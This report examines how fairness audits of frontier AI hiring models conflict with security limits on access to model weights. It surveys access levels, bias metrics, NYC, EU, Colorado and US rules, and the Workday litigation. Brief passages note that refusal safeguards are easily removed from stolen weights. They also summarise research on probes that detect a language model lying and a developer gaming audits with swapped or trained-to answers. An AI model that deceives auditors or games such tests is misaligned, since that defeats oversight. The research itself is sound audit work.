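# Fairness audits and security controls on access to frontier AI models

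## What each side asks for, and why the demands seem to conflict

A fairness audit is a systematic test of whether a system treats groups of people differently in ways that a law or standard forbids. Well-known audits have examined facial recognition and criminal-justice software, and auditors have more recently turned to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The companies that build these models restrict who can use them and how, partly because a model that can read a résumé may also be able to help with a cyberattack. Auditors want to see more of the models, which seems to conflict with protections against theft and misuse because those mostly work by limiting what people can see. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an unresolved struggle over access.

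### A hiring case

Suppose an employer uses a closed frontier model, which runs on the developer's servers and which customers can reach only through an interface, to screen several thousand résumés for entry-level jobs. For each résumé, the model returns "yes" (invite the applicant to a phone screen) or "no". A bias auditor wants to know whether the result depends on the applicant's sex or race, and asks the developer for the model's weights, training data and usage logs. The developer refuses all three requests, saying that granting them would be unsafe.

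The employer is invented, but its situation is fairly ordinary. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling by a federal judge in California that Workday, whose screening software nearly all Fortune 500 companies use, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The paper also tested fourteen language models on pairs of applicant profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, approved applicants with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Every later model tested showed either no significant gap or a gap in the other direction, of up to 3.01 points. Most of the later models also favoured women slightly.

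Salary estimates may show a different pattern from callbacks, so an auditor who checked only callbacks could miss a pay gap. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary for each. All five gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by roughly 1% to 3%. Part of the gap came from the wording the researchers attached to each sex ("technical lead" for a man, "people manager" for a woman), not from the name or pronouns.

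### What the auditor would be looking at

Weights are the numbers that make up a model, and training adjusts them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

When a model processes a résumé, it computes a long series of intermediate values called activations. It uses these to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token (a piece of text that may be a word or part of one), and then converts the logits into token probabilities. The employer sees only the word "yes", but the model might have given that word a probability of 0.95 or of 0.55.

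Training data is the material the model learned from, including any ratings people gave its earlier answers. Usage logs record what customers sent to the model and what it sent back. Here they would contain the real résumés and decisions, and the employer presumably has some of the same records. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, points out that auditing a whole system may take access to both the company that deploys it and the company that built the underlying model.

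People in the field usually sort access into four kinds, using terms from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), some of which come from software testing.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. That is enough to change the names on résumés, resubmit them and count how often the answer changes. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare this to crash-testing a car; an auditor with the weights could also inspect every component. Most outside evaluations currently stop at black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

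Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as token probabilities or some activations. If changing the name leaves the answer at "yes" but lowers its probability from 0.90 to 0.65, a black-box auditor would miss the difference or find it only by repeating the question many times. The difference would start to matter if the employer began to rank applicants by score. Token probabilities also make the audit cheaper, because the auditor needs fewer repeated queries to average out the randomness in a model's answers (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*).

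White-box access lets the auditor use the model's weights, activations and gradients, either directly or through a controlled interface. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one of the numbers behind it changed slightly. The auditor in the hiring case could test whether the activations reveal an applicant's sex even when the résumé has no name on it, or trace which phrases push the answer towards "no". Even if the model represents sex internally, its decisions may not depend on it, so the auditor still needs to check this evidence against the model's behaviour.

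Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as training data, documents, logs and internal test results. It is a separate kind of access rather than a deeper level, since an auditor can read the logs without using the model. Logs show how actual applicants fared, internal tests might show that the developer had already measured a gap, and training data might show that some group hardly appears in it. But Cen and Alur warn that the same data can produce many different models, so the data alone cannot establish how any one of them behaves.

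Auditors are asking for white-box access when they request weights, and for outside-the-box access when they request data and logs. Whether they have a legal right to any of this access is a separate question.

### Two ways to count a disparity

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' average rates of a favourable decision. In the notation Goyal and colleagues use, slightly simplified, it is

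gap = | E[f(x) | group 1] − E[f(x) | group 0] |

where f(x) is the model's decision on applicant x (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") and E is the average over the applicants in a group. The impact ratio, which New York City's rules on hiring tools require auditors to report, uses the same rates but divides them: one group's selection rate over the rate of the group that does best.

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply, and the model approves 120 of the men and 63 of the women. The approval rates are 30% and 21%, so the gap is 9 percentage points and the women's impact ratio is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. If the rates had been 80% and 71%, the gap would still be 9 points but the ratio would be about 0.89. The choice of measure matters most when few applicants are selected. In a field experiment in Boston and Chicago, which Gao and colleagues used as one of their templates, employers called back applicants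 with White-sounding names 50% more often than those with Black-sounding names. The gap was only about 3.2 points, but the impact ratio was about 0.67.

Neither number has a built-in threshold that separates fair from unfair. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), for instance, whoever commissions the audit chooses a tolerance, and a model passes if its estimated gap falls within it. Other fairness measures, such as a comparison of error rates between groups, also require the true outcomes, and an employer seldom learns how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

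Both calculations need only the decisions and each applicant's group, so any claim that the auditor also needs the model's weights or activations requires a further argument.

### Why a leaked model is a different kind of problem

California's SB 53 (2025), a law on large AI developers, defines catastrophic risk fairly concretely. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

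Catastrophic risk controls are measures meant to prevent a model from contributing to mass harm. The ones at issue here limit who can reach the model and how. The main worries are that someone will steal the model or gain a kind of access that makes it easier to misuse for mass harm. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues concentrate on theft of the weights by various kinds of attackers.

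While a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor requests, limit their rate and block a user at any time (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Release*). The developer can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who has a copy of the weights can use the model without being monitored or blocked, and can undo the refusals with some further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes safeguards as much easier to remove once the weights are available.

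The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. A model's weights are files, and people can duplicate files indefinitely. A company can replace a leaked password, but changing the weights on its own servers does not affect a copy elsewhere. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue that models anyone can download can spread worldwide and cannot be retracted, so one bad decision about access creates a global risk that lasts indefinitely. They are discussing deliberate release, but a stolen model could spread in the same way once the thief passes it on.

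The auditor's request is alarming because the model is general, even though the auditor cares only about hiring. The weights that sort résumés might also help someone plan an attack, and the developer has no separate hiring part to hand over. If the employer had used a small classifier built only to score résumés, a leak might cost the vendor a good deal of money, but it would hardly endanger the public.

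### The argument in three premises

Put together, these demands give an argument that audits and security cannot both have what they need:

1. A credible fairness audit needs deep access to the model.
2. Deep access raises the risk that someone steals the model or misuses it for mass harm.
3. No arrangement gives the auditor deep access without raising that risk.

"Deep access" here means roughly what the auditor in the hiring case wants, which is white-box access and the developer's internal material. If all three premises hold, one has to give up either credible fairness audits of frontier models or some protection against catastrophe. Rejecting any one premise is enough to avoid this choice.

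Whether an audit needs deep access depends on what it has to establish. *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by the professional algorithm auditor mathbabe, argues that auditors should determine whether something is going wrong and leave it to engineers to find out where. Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum, and not always enough. For example, it reveals nothing about what the developers intended, which much of US law considers when assigning blame.

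Every additional person with access to a valuable system adds some risk. This is a good argument against giving auditors deep access only if the added risk is large enough to weigh against discrimination that would otherwise go unnoticed. The risk could well be large for a copy of the weights and tiny for a summary of internal test results, and calling both "deep access" hides this difference.

The claim that no arrangement will work is the easiest of the three to refute, because a single working arrangement would disprove it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, grant that deeper access can create more opportunities for reverse engineering and theft of weights, but think that technical, legal and physical safeguards can likely mitigate the problem. They discuss testing for dangerous capabilities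 rather than bias, though both require much of the same access. Bucknall and colleagues are less satisfied with existing methods, partly because the auditor also needs to keep its tests secret. A developer that sees the test résumés could train its model to do well on those specific résumés.

### Security, trade secrets and privacy

The argument concerns only security, the need to keep a dangerous model from thieves and from people who would misuse it. A developer that turns an auditor away may have other reasons for secrecy. It may want to stop rivals from copying something expensive, or to protect the privacy of people whose words and personal details are in the training data and logs. Goyal and colleagues, summarising why companies resist giving auditors more access, name trade secrets and privacy, neither of which has much to do with mass harm.

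Developers have a different mix of reasons for withholding each thing an auditor might request. According to Bucknall and colleagues, they guard weights both because training is so expensive and because a leak could enable misuse or threaten national security. They withhold details of the model's design and training mainly for commercial reasons. Training data is expensive to assemble and may contain personal information that data-protection law restricts. Bucknall and colleagues add that a developer may also keep its data private to shield itself from copyright claims, which is a motive that an auditor has little reason to respect.

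SB 53 at least distinguishes between some of these grounds for withholding information. It requires developers to publish safety documents but allows redactions needed to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

The developer in the hiring case gave safety as its reason for refusing everything. Safety is a serious reason to withhold the weights but a weak one to withhold the employer's own logs, since old résumés marked "yes" or "no" are of little use to anyone building a weapon. The better objection to sharing those logs is that they expose the applicants, the people the audit should protect. Removing every name and every sign of sex or race would also remove what the auditor needs to compare the groups. To protect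 trade secrets, a contract can bind the auditor to silence, and a court can award damages if the auditor breaks it. But damages would be a poor remedy if someone had already used a stolen model to hurt people.

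## What fairness rules let auditors see

The auditor in the hiring case wants weights, training data and usage logs. Whether anyone has to hand them over depends mostly on who is asking, but also on where the employer hires and what the system does. Regulators can demand a lot, while a private auditor mostly gets what the employer or its vendor is willing to supply. New York City, Colorado, US federal and European Union rules mainly concern statistics and documents. One European provision clearly extends to model weights, but it does not cover hiring software.

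### Outcome statistics in New York City

Local Law 144 took effect in New York City in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Employers there may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

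*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains how auditors calculate the impact ratio for tools that score applicants instead of selecting them. The auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This measure can miss disparities among the top scorers. For example, half the men and half the women might score above the median even though the top 5%, the only people the employer interviews, are nearly all men.

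Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (the "four-fifths rule"), although the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces many of the country's workplace discrimination laws, calls this a rule of thumb. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with Local Law 144, but rejected applicants could use that ratio as evidence in a lawsuit.

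None of this requires the model itself, which can stay with the vendor. As Cen and Alur point out, the city's rules let the auditor, or whoever sets auditing standards, decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect, so an auditor may still ask for the weights.

### How the New York audits turned out

When Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, the students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether their software counts as an automated hiring tool. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed.

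Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. About 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the data behind them was often poor. The law lets an auditor use "test data" when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant result, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random-number function, so the audit did not measure how the tool treats anyone. Most reports used records of real applicants, but the law also lets auditors pool records from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit containing little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues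 often could not tell how much of the data was the employer's.

Missing demographic data was the more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and several audits lacked this information for far more applicants than they had it for. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues supposed that all *x* applicants with unknown membership belonged to a single group, and calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that group could have had:

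selected / (applied + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

In the hiring case, the employer's model approved 120 of 400 men and 63 of 300 women, for an impact ratio of 0.70. Suppose another 100 applicants had left the question about sex blank. If all of them were women and the model rejected them all, the women's rate would be 63/400, or about 16%. If it approved them all, the rate would be 163/400, or about 41%. With the men's rate held at 30%, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.53 to 1.36, so the auditor could not tell which sex had the higher approval rate.

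By this calculation, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the audits that reported how many applicants were missing. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure fell to 28%, which is still high given that the ratio is the test's main output.

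Access to the model's weights would have fixed little of this. An auditor could use the weights to run new experiments on the model, but not to find out which of last year's applicants were women or what cut-off score the employer used.

Enforcement has also been weak. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. After an outside review criticised the city's enforcement, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) predicted a stricter phase, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

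### What European authorities can demand

The EU's AI Act gives officials much deeper access than New York does. It classes hiring software as "high-risk" and puts most of the duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or puts its name to it. Most of those duties are not yet in force. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed most of the high-risk obligations for stand-alone systems, which include hiring tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

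Article 10 will require providers to examine their data for bias and correct it. To do so, they may need to know people's ethnic origin or disabilities. European data-protection law treats both, though not sex or age, as special categories that companies usually may not process. The omnibus put the exception for bias work into a new Article 4a. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, the provider may use such data only where strictly necessary, and only if the work cannot be done with other data, including synthetic data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the change extends the legal basis for this kind of processing. The exception helps a company audit itself, but the 2024 version, in Article 10(5), barred the provider from passing the data to other parties, which would have included an outside auditor.

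Article 74, as adopted in 2024, gives broader access to national market surveillance authorities, the regulators that police products on sale. They are entitled to full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, limited to what they need for their tasks. The provider can give this access remotely, with security safeguards. To get source code, an authority must make a reasoned request, need the code to assess whether the system meets the act's requirements, and show that tests and audits based on the data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

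Equality bodies, perhaps the nearest thing Europe has to public fairness auditors, get less access. Article 77 of the 2024 act lets authorities that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, obtain the documentation that the act requires companies to keep. If the documents are not enough to determine whether discrimination occurred, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. The equality body takes part in the test but has no right of its own to the source code or weights.

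The clearest reference to weights is in Annex VII, which governs notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify some systems before they go on sale. A notified body can see the training, validation and testing data. It can also get access to "the training and trained models of the AI system, including its relevant parameters", and a neural network's parameters include its weights. But it can get this model access only when it needs it to check conformity, and only "after all other reasonable means to verify conformity have been exhausted" and have proved insufficient.

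The clause on weights applies only to systems that a notified body certifies. Under the 2024 act, these are certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and some products that already need outside certification, such as medical devices. Providers of hiring systems assess their own compliance under Article 43, so nobody can use the clause to get the weights of a résumé screener.

The European Commission's AI Office has a separate power over general-purpose models, which is more relevant to frontier developers. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model to assess compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is an interface that lets one program use another.) The article does not mention weights, and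 it is unclear whether this wording covers them. The act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so the Commission could arguably use this power to investigate discrimination by a widely used model. It may also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, which could give an outside auditor access.

Article 78 requires everyone who obtains information this way to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it. These rules are sensible for trade secrets and personal data, but an authority that is legally required to protect frontier model weights may not have enough security to stop a capable thief.

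### Researchers and large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, is unusual in giving access to researchers as well as officials. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator under Article 40 for data held by very large platforms and search engines, which are those the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, which under this law include harm to the right to non-discrimination. If the regulator approves the researchers and their project, the platform must provide the data.

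LinkedIn is one of the designated platforms, so a university team could use Article 40 to study whether LinkedIn shows well-paid jobs to men more often than to women. Article 40 does not cover résumé-screening software that a vendor sells to employers. Most professional auditors could not use the article, because applicants must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests.

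Researchers must also show that they can keep the data secure and confidential. A platform has 15 days to object that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or expose confidential information such as trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to provide the data or other data that would suffice. This seems better than a flat refusal on security grounds, which the developer gave the auditor in the hiring case. Regulators can also require a platform to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. Article 40 covers data and explanations and does not mention model weights.

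### Colorado and federal purchasing

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have been the most demanding fairness law in the United States. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* says that the law also drops the annual impact assessments, though companies that build or use covered systems must still make disclosures and keep records.

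Colorado's new law covers automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions about people. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The state attorney general must write rules clarifying the disclosure requirements by the same date, so some details may still change (Greenberg Traurig, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, so an auditor whom a company turns away cannot sue under it.

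President Trump's executive order of July 2025 on "unbiased" AI requires that language models bought by federal agencies be truthful and ideologically neutral. It does not address disparities such as a gap between men's and women's callbacks, but it directed the Office of Management and Budget to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose model weights. Under the office's resulting guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies should, "where practicable", avoid compelling vendors to reveal "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights".

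This protects vendors in most cases, but less than a ban would, because an agency could decide that it was not practicable to avoid the request. Documents are plainly meant to be enough under the guidance. Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides, and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for details of training, system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question) and content filters, and for the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls the guidance relatively limited because it does not prohibit agencies from buying any particular model. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation could still lose its contract.

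### What Workday has had to disclose

Lawsuits can force disclosures that no audit law requires, because US procedure lets each side demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a process known as discovery. *Mobley v. Workday* is an obvious example. Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He says that employers using the company's platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs.

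In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Mobley asked early on for the group labels in the data Workday had used to test its models for bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler accepted this. She did not explain in her order how Workday had tested for bias without labels. The company might have inferred people's groups from their names or used some other substitute.

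A year later, the plaintiffs asked for the bias tests themselves. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Beeler refused in May 2026, holding that attorney-client privilege protected the data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give the company legal advice. The testing code and results were also privileged, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, and the district judge let the decision stand in June. Beeler did reject Workday's argument that the evidence was irrelevant, Favro notes in *AI Governance*.

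The ruling gives companies a reason to keep some tests from auditors. Houston Harbaugh, a firm that advises defendants, thinks Workday would probably have lost the privilege if it had prepared the tests for a regulator, and recommends that companies keep tests for legal advice separate from tests for compliance. A company that follows this advice might show auditors its compliance tests while its lawyers keep the more candid ones. Secure hardware would not solve this problem, because the company would be withholding those tests for legal reasons rather than security reasons.

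Workday did have to produce its own workforce reports to two federal agencies, because it uses the same AI tools in its own hiring. Such reports can show who works at Workday, but little about whom the software rejected. The court also required the company to identify customers that used certain AI features, so their applicants could join the age claim (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*). Workday was to give its list of employers to a third-party administrator, according to HR Dive. The plaintiffs at one point also wanted applicants' names, but then conceded they did not need them.

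Judges often attach protective orders to disclosures like these. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Model Stipulated Protective Order* (2022), a template for ordinary cases, covers confidential, proprietary or private material and limits its use outside the lawsuit. The same court's template for patent and trade-secret cases is stricter about source code, which the other side must read in a secured room on a secured computer with no internet connection. A judge could presumably order something similar for model weights, although running a frontier model takes much more hardware than reading code.

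So far the reported disputes in *Mobley* have concerned tests, applicant records and workforce reports rather than model weights. The plaintiffs' most serious gap may be a lack of age data. In November 2026, Workday told the court that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age because the data from discovery did not include it (Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026)). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the court will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027. If Workday is right, the plaintiffs are missing the same kind of column that was missing from many of the New York audits.

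### The employer is audited, but the developer has the model

Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, who often know little about the software they use. In *Mobley*, the plaintiffs sued the vendor, Workday, and sought the records of people who had applied to its customers. Workday stored those records, but its contracts gave ownership to the customers, and Beeler ruled that Workday had no legal right to obtain them on demand. When the plaintiffs subpoenaed other companies, some replied that the plaintiffs should ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone involved to agree on a solution.

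CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to negotiate rights to their applicants' data and scores, and to the results of any bias testing, before they sign a vendor contract. That is good advice, though a small employer may have little bargaining power against a large vendor.

A frontier model can add a third company when an employer buys screening software from a vendor and the software sends each résumé to a model that someone else developed. The Office of Management and Budget recognises that when a government agency buys through a reseller, what it can learn depends on whether the original developer is willing to cooperate.

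European law partly addresses this problem. Under Article 25 of the 2024 AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. This might happen to the employer in the hiring case, and an authority could then demand training data that the employer has never seen. Under Article 75, an authority that cannot get information about the underlying model "despite having made all appropriate efforts to obtain that information" can ask the AI Office to enforce access. A private auditor hired by the employer has no such backing and has to rely on contracts.

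### Who can demand the weights

None of these rules gives an ordinary fairness auditor a right to a model's weights. As a last resort, a notified body can get the weights of systems it certifies, and the AI Office might be able to get those of general-purpose models. A US agency could ask for weights, though the budget office advises against it. A developer that refuses to give its weights to an employer's auditor is therefore unlikely to be breaking any fairness rule described here.

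That does not show that auditors can manage without them. Lawmakers may have asked for too little, and the New York audits give little reason to ask only for statistics. But the faults that Gerchick and colleagues found were mostly in applicants' records, which are much less dangerous to share than a frontier model.

| Rule or case | What it opens | Who receives it | Safeguard or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
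| New York City Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by race and sex | The independent auditor; the public gets a summary | The public sees only totals; auditors may leave out groups under 2% of the data |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 4a | Sensitive personal data for finding and correcting bias | The system's provider | Only if other data, including synthetic data, cannot do the job |
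| EU AI Act, Article 74 | Documents and datasets; source code | Market surveillance authorities | Source code only after other checks fail; Article 78 confidentiality |
| EU AI Act, Article 77 | Documents; a test of the system if these are insufficient | Equality and other rights bodies | The market surveillance authority organises the test; Article 78 |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | A general-purpose model, through an API or other technical means, including source code | The AI Office and experts it appoints | The request must give reasons; Article 78 |
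| EU AI Act, Annex VII | Datasets; the trained model and its parameters | Notified bodies | Parameters only after other reasonable means fail; does not cover hiring tools |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Platform data; explanations of algorithms for regulators | Regulators and approved researchers | Security conditions; the platform can propose alternatives |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Disclosures about automated decisions; companies must also keep records | Mainly the people affected | Only the attorney general enforces it |
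| US budget office guidance on "unbiased" AI | Policies and model summaries; sometimes system prompts and bias-test results | Federal agencies buying language models | Agencies should avoid demanding weights where practicable |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Workday's workforce reports; a list of employers | The plaintiffs; a third-party administrator for the list | Privilege protects the bias tests; customers own the applicant data |

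## How much access a measurement of bias needs

Fairness rules mostly give auditors statistics and documents, which may or may not be enough to measure bias. If the developer is honest, the model the auditor queries is the one the employer uses, and it treats test résumés like any others. The auditor can then learn quite a lot just by sending résumés and counting the answers.

### Estimating a gap from queries alone

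Suppose the auditor in the hiring case sends the model equal numbers of men's and women's résumés, and it approves 30% of the men and 25% of the women. The gap is 5 percentage points in this sample, but another sample would have given a slightly different number. The usual 95% margin of error for a difference between two rates is

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ )

where p₁ and p₀ are the two approval rates and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of résumés in each group. With 1,250 résumés per group, this gives 1.96 × √(0.21/1,250 + 0.1875/1,250), or about 3.5 points. The true gap is probably somewhere between 1.5 and 8.5 points, so the auditor can conclude that the model favours men but not that the gap exceeds a tolerance of, say, 3 points. With 10,000 résumés per group the margin falls to about 1.2 points, which settles the matter. Halving the margin always takes four times as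 many queries.

Neither the gap nor the margin requires access to the model's weights or activations, which is why *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* uses demographic parity for its black-box audits.

The formula assumes that the résumés are independent random draws from the applicants the auditor wants to draw conclusions about. If they all came from software engineers, 10,000 queries would give a precise answer for software engineers but perhaps a wrong one for nurses. Sending the same 100 résumés 100 times each is also less informative than sending 10,000 different ones, because repetition averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not the chance involved in picking the résumés. The auditor also needs to know each applicant's group, which was often missing from the data in the New York audits.

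An auditor can get a smaller margin of error by sending each résumé twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Suppose that in 1,250 such pairs the model approves only the man's version 7% of the time and only the woman's version 2% of the time. The gap is still 5 points, but the margin is about 1.6 points instead of 3.5, because the two versions differ only in the name. However, this test measures only the effect of the name. A model that marks people down for career breaks could treat both versions of every résumé identically and still reject more of the women who apply.

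More access also can't settle which measure of bias is right. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false alarm rate differed between Black and White defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard, calibration, which roughly means that a given score corresponds to the same risk of reoffending in each group. A later auditing tool confirmed both claims. The two sides disagreed about the definition of fairness, and access to the tool's weights would not have resolved that.

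### Trading access against data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tested how much access adds. For three audit tasks, they replaced the human auditor with a "probe", a neural network trained to carry out the audit. They varied the probe's size, how many queries it got and how much of the audited model it could see.

| | Estimating a fairness gap | Spotting swapped answers | Spotting lies |
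|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access, from least to most | Decision; logit; three layers of activations | Decision; logit; three layers of activations | Reply text; summary of token probabilities; activations at six depths |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
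| Compute (size of the probe) | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

In the fairness task, each classifier took five numbers as input, one of which marked the person's group, and returned a yes or no. The researchers trained each classifier on its own synthetic data and rewarded or penalised unequal treatment to different degrees, so some classifiers had large gaps in treatment between groups and others had almost none. The probe estimated this gap from a batch of queries and the classifier's responses. The researchers scored the probe on classifiers not used to train it.

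Data and compute helped much more than access. For reasonably large probes, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries, while more access cut it by only 1 to 3 points. With 100 queries and a large probe, the yes-or-no decisions alone gave a fairly accurate estimate, and the activations added little.

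The benefit from compute may be partly an artefact of the method. The probe had to learn from examples how to compare two groups, whereas a human auditor can subtract one average from the other in a spreadsheet. The result on access is more convincing, because the experiment gave the auditor very little data, which left room for a look inside the model to help. By the formula above, 50 queries per group would leave a margin of about 17 points at the approval rates in the hiring example. With only 4 or 10 queries, access to the inside of the model reduced the error by just 1 or 2 points.

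However, these were tiny synthetic classifiers, and the fairness task did not include a language model. A résumé screener reads free text, and an auditor could easily fail to think of the kind of text that causes trouble. The experiment also tested access only up to activations. Goyal and colleagues leave weights and training data, two of the things the auditor in the hiring case asked for, to future work. The basic reason for the result should still apply to language models, since a parity gap is a difference between average outputs whatever produces them, but the exact numbers will probably differ.

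The results differed on the other two tasks. In the second, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC, which here is the chance that it rates a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A probe given only decisions scored about 0.5, the same as guessing, however much data it had. On average, the logit raised the score by 0.08, the activations nearest the output by 0.06 and those nearest the input by 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

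In the third task, the probe's job was to detect whether a language model's reply was a lie. Access to the activations nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and deeper layers added very little. A probe with 3,000 transcripts but no activations scored 0.90, one with 100 transcripts and a single layer of activations scored 0.92, and one with 3,000 transcripts and a single layer scored 0.98. But on kinds of lies that were not in the training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and the most data, and more access sometimes lowered the score.

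The case for internal access is therefore stronger for an auditor checking whether a model lies, or whether someone has tampered with its answers, than for one checking whether it approves fewer women than men.

### The case that black-box audits are insufficient

Casper and colleagues viewed black-box audits much less favourably in 2024. Many of their arguments concern dangerous behaviour rather than bias, and these are stronger than their other arguments.

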